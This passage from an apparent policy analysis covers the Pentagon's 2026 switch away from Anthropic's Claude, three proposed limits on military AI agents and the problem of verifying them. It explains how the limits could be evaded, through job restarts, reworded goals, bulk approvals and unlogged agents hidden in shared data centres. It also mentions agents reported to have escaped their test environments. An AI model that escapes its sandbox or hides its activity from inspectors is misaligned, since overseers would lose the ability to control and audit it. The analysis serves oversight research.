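The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the ban by letter on March 4. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By September 10, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and Emil Michael expected to finish that month. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The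 Pentagon had originally aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that target because Claude was part of too many systems.

Scientific American reported that the work was slow because engineers had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon policy adviser, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Every model also makes its own mistakes, so people who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong had to learn where another model does.

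Even so, the Pentagon changed its main supplier in about seven months, partly during a war. This is strong evidence that a large military can leave a particular developer. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. He had a strong incentive to present the change as a success, but Vincent's report shows that the replacements were working well enough for people to compare them.

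Other general-purpose models took over Claude's work, so the change doesn't show that a military can do without agents. No official has described a command going without language models while waiting for a replacement. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", and his remedy was to buy several. That left the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer, but probably at least as dependent on general-purpose models as a group.

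It also doesn't show that the military already relies on agents. In the published examples, Claude answered questions and summarized documents inside Maven, and a person took the next step. An office that loses such a tool works more slowly, but its staff still know how to do the job.

Reliance on an agent could deepen if a military decided to cut the staff who used to do the work, though buying the agent would not cause this alone. Suppose a headquarters has ten people who plan vehicle movements, and three years after it brings in an agent, only two remain. Replacing the agent's model might take months, but training eight new planners would take years, and the two who stayed might no longer practice the work.

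Armed forces could measure how much they depend on agents by switching them off for a week of an exercise and comparing the plans with those from an ordinary week. They already train without satellite navigation because an enemy might jam it. If the staff coped without agents, the command could accept a restriction with little disruption. No such test appears in the public evidence.

The third step of the argument therefore holds for general models but remains unproved for agents. It may also get cause and effect partly wrong. Hegseth treated speed as decisive in his January strategy, before the Pentagon had launched Agent Network, so officials wanted agents before they depended on them. Officials would still want them if every developer refused to sell, and a rich government could build agents from open models. Buying adds working connections, trained users and, eventually, smaller staffs,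 all of which make stopping harder.

### Three possible rules, applied to three systems

An abstract restriction is easy to support or oppose, so it helps to try specific ones. Suppose governments adopted one of three rules:

- a cap of one hour on how long an agent may act without a person's approval;
- a ban on agents with open-ended goals, meaning goals that no result would finish;
- a requirement that a person approve each consequential action, such as sending an order, spending money, changing a shared record or cutting off a computer.

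The details of these rules and the interpretations in the table are original to this reference. The three systems are the office agents that staff build on GenAI.mil, the Agent Network that searches intelligence systems for commanders, and the agents that Army Cyber Command trains to do parts of specialists' jobs.

| Rule | GenAI.mil's office agents | Agent Network | Army Cyber Command's agents |
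|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour cap | Nearly all could go on; a long overnight job would have to pause | Continuous scanning would have to stop, or get approval every hour | Short supervised tasks could go on; long hunts would have to pause |
| No open-ended goals | Drafting could go on; "deal with whatever arrives in my inbox" would have to stop | The standing search would have to stop; a search for one named thing could go on | Permanent guard duty would have to stop; checking a list of computers could go on |
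| Approval for consequential actions | Drafting could go on; a person would have to send or file the result | By the Pentagon's account, nothing would have to stop | Reading records could go on; blocking a user or changing a firewall would need a person |

The cap's effect depends on how the hour is counted. A programmer could evade it with software that ends each job after 59 minutes and starts another. To prevent this, the hour would have to run from the last time a person approved the whole chain of work, however many agents took part.

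The rule would also have to specify whether reading counts as acting. If it doesn't, Agent Network could scan day and night without approval, but if it does, the approvals could pile up. A command running 500 agents around the clock with hourly approval would have to make 12,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, they would take 200 hours, or the full working day of 25 people. A busy command would be tempted to approve them in bulk, which would meet the rule without anyone thinking about the agents' work.

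The ban on open-ended goals would change Agent Network most. Its agents look for anything a commander might want to act on, and that job never ends. Under the ban, an officer could still ask them to find a particular missile launcher within six hours. The system would become more like the collection of separate services Drexler proposed, but it would lose the ability to find things nobody had thought to ask about, which may be a large part of its value.

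However, officials can get around a ban on open-ended goals by rewording them. Instead of telling an agent to "watch this network", they can tell it to "watch this network until midnight" and repeat the instruction the next day. A workable ban would have to limit repeated tasks too, which would also restrict harmless ones, such as a daily summary of late aircraft.

The Pentagon already says that commanders make every decision in Agent Network, so the approval rule would be the easiest of the three for it to accept. But the rule would not stop the agents from discarding good options before the commander sees them, because discarding an option is not an action in the ordinary sense.

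The approval rule would restrict Army Cyber Command in a different way. Its agents could search logs and write reports but could not shut out an intruder without an operator's approval. That would defeat the purpose of Project Griffin, in which the Army wants agents to respond to attacks that move too fast for people. The Army would probably ask for an exemption here before anywhere else, and it would have a reasonable case. One answer would be to let an agent take a few defensive steps that an operator can easily undo, such as disconnecting a computer for ten minutes, but not delete files or enter anyone else's network.

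All three rules would still allow most of the office work done on GenAI.mil. A restriction written in 2026 would therefore block little of the work that most of the Pentagon's users do now, but much more of what the Pentagon hopes to do next. The commanders and companies behind a few ambitious projects would probably object most strongly.

### What an inspector would need to see

Two copies of the same model could run in one data center, one processing insurance claims and the other helping a military command. An inspector who examined only the model files would find no difference, because the differences that matter for the rules are in the instructions, tools and permissions each copy is given.

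To check the one-hour cap, the inspector would need a log with the time of every action and human approval. To check the ban on open-ended goals, they would have to read the instructions given to each agent. To check the approval rule, they would need a list of the tools each agent could use and a record of who approved each action. For all three rules, they would also need some assurance that nobody was running other, unrecorded agents.

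GenAI.mil is the easiest of the three systems to inspect because it handles unclassified work. An inspector general could read a sample of its logs, with private details about personnel removed. Inspecting Agent Network would be far more sensitive, because its instructions show what commanders are looking for and its logs could reveal which intelligence sources they have. An enemy who read Army Cyber Command's logs would learn which intrusions the Army had noticed.

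A domestic inspector with a security clearance could read an agent's classified records, but a foreign inspector almost certainly could not. An international restriction would need inspectors whom other countries trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that countries will not trust one another to enforce an agreement on themselves. It describes "verification authorities", which could be a technical body with staff from some of the member states. It also says that the choice of inspectors affects the security risk and whether governments would accept them. That proposal concerns research on frontier AI. Inspecting an agent during a military operation would be harder because the evidence would include the operation's secrets.

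Some partial solutions exist. A command could give inspectors only the times of actions and approvals. It could also immediately give them a digital fingerprint of each day's full log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. If a dispute arose years later, the command could release the log for one day, and inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since.

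A fingerprint would not prove that the log was complete, but inspectors could compare the logged jobs with the total computing done in the building. If those jobs accounted for only 60 percent of the chips' running time, the operator would have to explain the rest. In a data center shared with civilian customers, the operator could easily attribute the rest to them, since millions of ordinary requests could hide a few hundred secret AI agents. Separate buildings for military computing would make this check easier, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for $46 billion in computing infrastructure that could provide them. But those buildings would be on military sites, where outside inspectors have the least access.

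Restrictions on general agents would be harder to verify than START's limits on missiles. A missile is large, takes months to build and is made for military use. A general agent can also do civilian work, such as processing insurance claims, and an administrator can create one by changing the settings on a model that is already running. That change could be made hours after an inspector had left. Occasional visits would therefore prove very little, and an international restriction on use would need continuous records.

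### What a large buyer could demand

Military buying could also help those who want limits on general agents. A large buyer can set conditions for several developers at once without a treaty or new law. The Pentagon could require every supplier to record each action its agents take, let independent testers try each new model, and stop any job that no person has approved within an hour. The Army has already asked bidders for similar safeguards in Project Griffin.

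The Pentagon has recently shown that it can ask a lot of AI companies. Eight agreed to supply its classified networks after it asked for fast updates and freedom from the developers' own limits. Companies that accepted those terms would probably also accept demands for better logs and tests, especially if their rivals had to meet the same demands.

Good record-keeping could then spread beyond the military. The products the Pentagon buys look much like commercial ones, so a developer that built a reliable action log to meet the Pentagon's demands might sell the same feature to banks and hospitals. This is a guess about how companies would behave, and no published example yet shows it happening with agents. If it did, much of the technology for checking compliance would already exist for a later government that wanted to restrict agents.

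US Transportation Command used bounded services, in the form of small applications, to meet urgent wartime needs. If such services can meet most military needs, armed forces have less reason to resist a restriction on general agents, which strengthens the case for one and weakens the second step of the argument. Most current office work could continue under the three rules, which also suggests that armed forces would have less reason to resist.

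The main weakness of this opposite case is that it depends on what the buyer wants. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders used their purchasing power mainly to get models faster and remove developers' limits. Under Hegseth's strategy, a board can waive any requirement that isn't in law, so a future secretary could write strict testing rules and the next could drop them. Contract conditions would last longer if Congress put them into the annual defense act.

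Some supporters of restriction may also have mixed views of good purchasing rules. Tests and logs make agents safer to use, which helps prevent accidents but also makes agents easier to spread through an armed force. Careful buying could therefore work against the aim that nobody build or depend on general agents at all.

### The state as customer and supervisor

The US government also oversees the companies from which it buys. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control over its frontier models:

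- internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Under the accord, companies should also prevent their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", a response to the break-ins that several companies had reported that summer. The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start".

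The accord covers four of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan. Oracle and Reflection did not sign either. The accord therefore covers the suppliers of the best-known frontier models on those networks, but not Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, whose cloud services can host such models.

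In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

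None of this clearly covers what the military does with a model. An auditor could test a model before OpenAI or Google delivers it, including a version tuned for military work if the auditor has a security clearance. But the published commitments do not give auditors access to classified networks, and in Anthropic's case even the developer could not see what its military customer was doing. The phrase "in unintended ways" could also allow an agent that the Army deliberately sends into a foreign network. These are interpretations of a very short document, and the companies' detailed standards could go further.

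The officials who oversee AI safety also have an interest in acquiring new models. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates the government's AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Emil Michael among its members, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the defense secretary. Michael is a vice chair and attended the meeting that produced the December dates. He therefore helps supervise the safety of companies whose newest models he wants quickly and without the developers' limits. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes him as wary of slower development and new regulation.

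This is awkward for Anthropic. Michael wrote the memo that called the company a security risk, and on September 25 a court upheld one of the resulting bans. Four days later, Amodei signed the accord. Michael then became a vice chair of the group that oversees the accord. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped their test environments. A developer in this position might hesitate to tell its supervisor about a problem that its customer could use against it.

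The double role has some advantages. A government that uses these agents every day learns how they fail, and some of that knowledge is classified. It also has a strong interest in products that work. The Pentagon could turn the accord's voluntary promises into contract terms, and a company that broke them could lose the sale. Scott Kupor, also a vice chair, and other officials think audits and reports to boards also expose a company to legal risks under securities law that rival ordinary regulation. Those risks would give executives a reason to take an auditor's warning seriously, but they would not affect a military office that ignored one.

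The United States has had trouble with such arrangements before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought that promoting the industry had made the commission regulate it less strictly. The current task force is even less independent, since it has no budget or legal authority of its own and reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

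The government's roles as customer and supervisor already conflict over timing. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. Participation is voluntary and the examination can last up to a month, according to Newsday (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Curi wrote that the Commerce Department manages these reviews and had used them for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon's own 30-day target starts only at public release, so the two periods don't overlap. Still, each extra week of review makes the military wait longer for a model, which gives the Pentagon a reason to want faster reviews.

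The task force's report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities is due in the first half of February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability". That topic is broad enough to include the government's own AI agents, but nothing published so far commits the advisers to examine them.

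The accord could conceivably be a first step toward an international restriction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes transparency and confidence-building before any binding limits, as past arms control often did. Outside audits of frontier models would fit that stage if other governments could see some of the results and China's developers accepted similar audits. But under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board.
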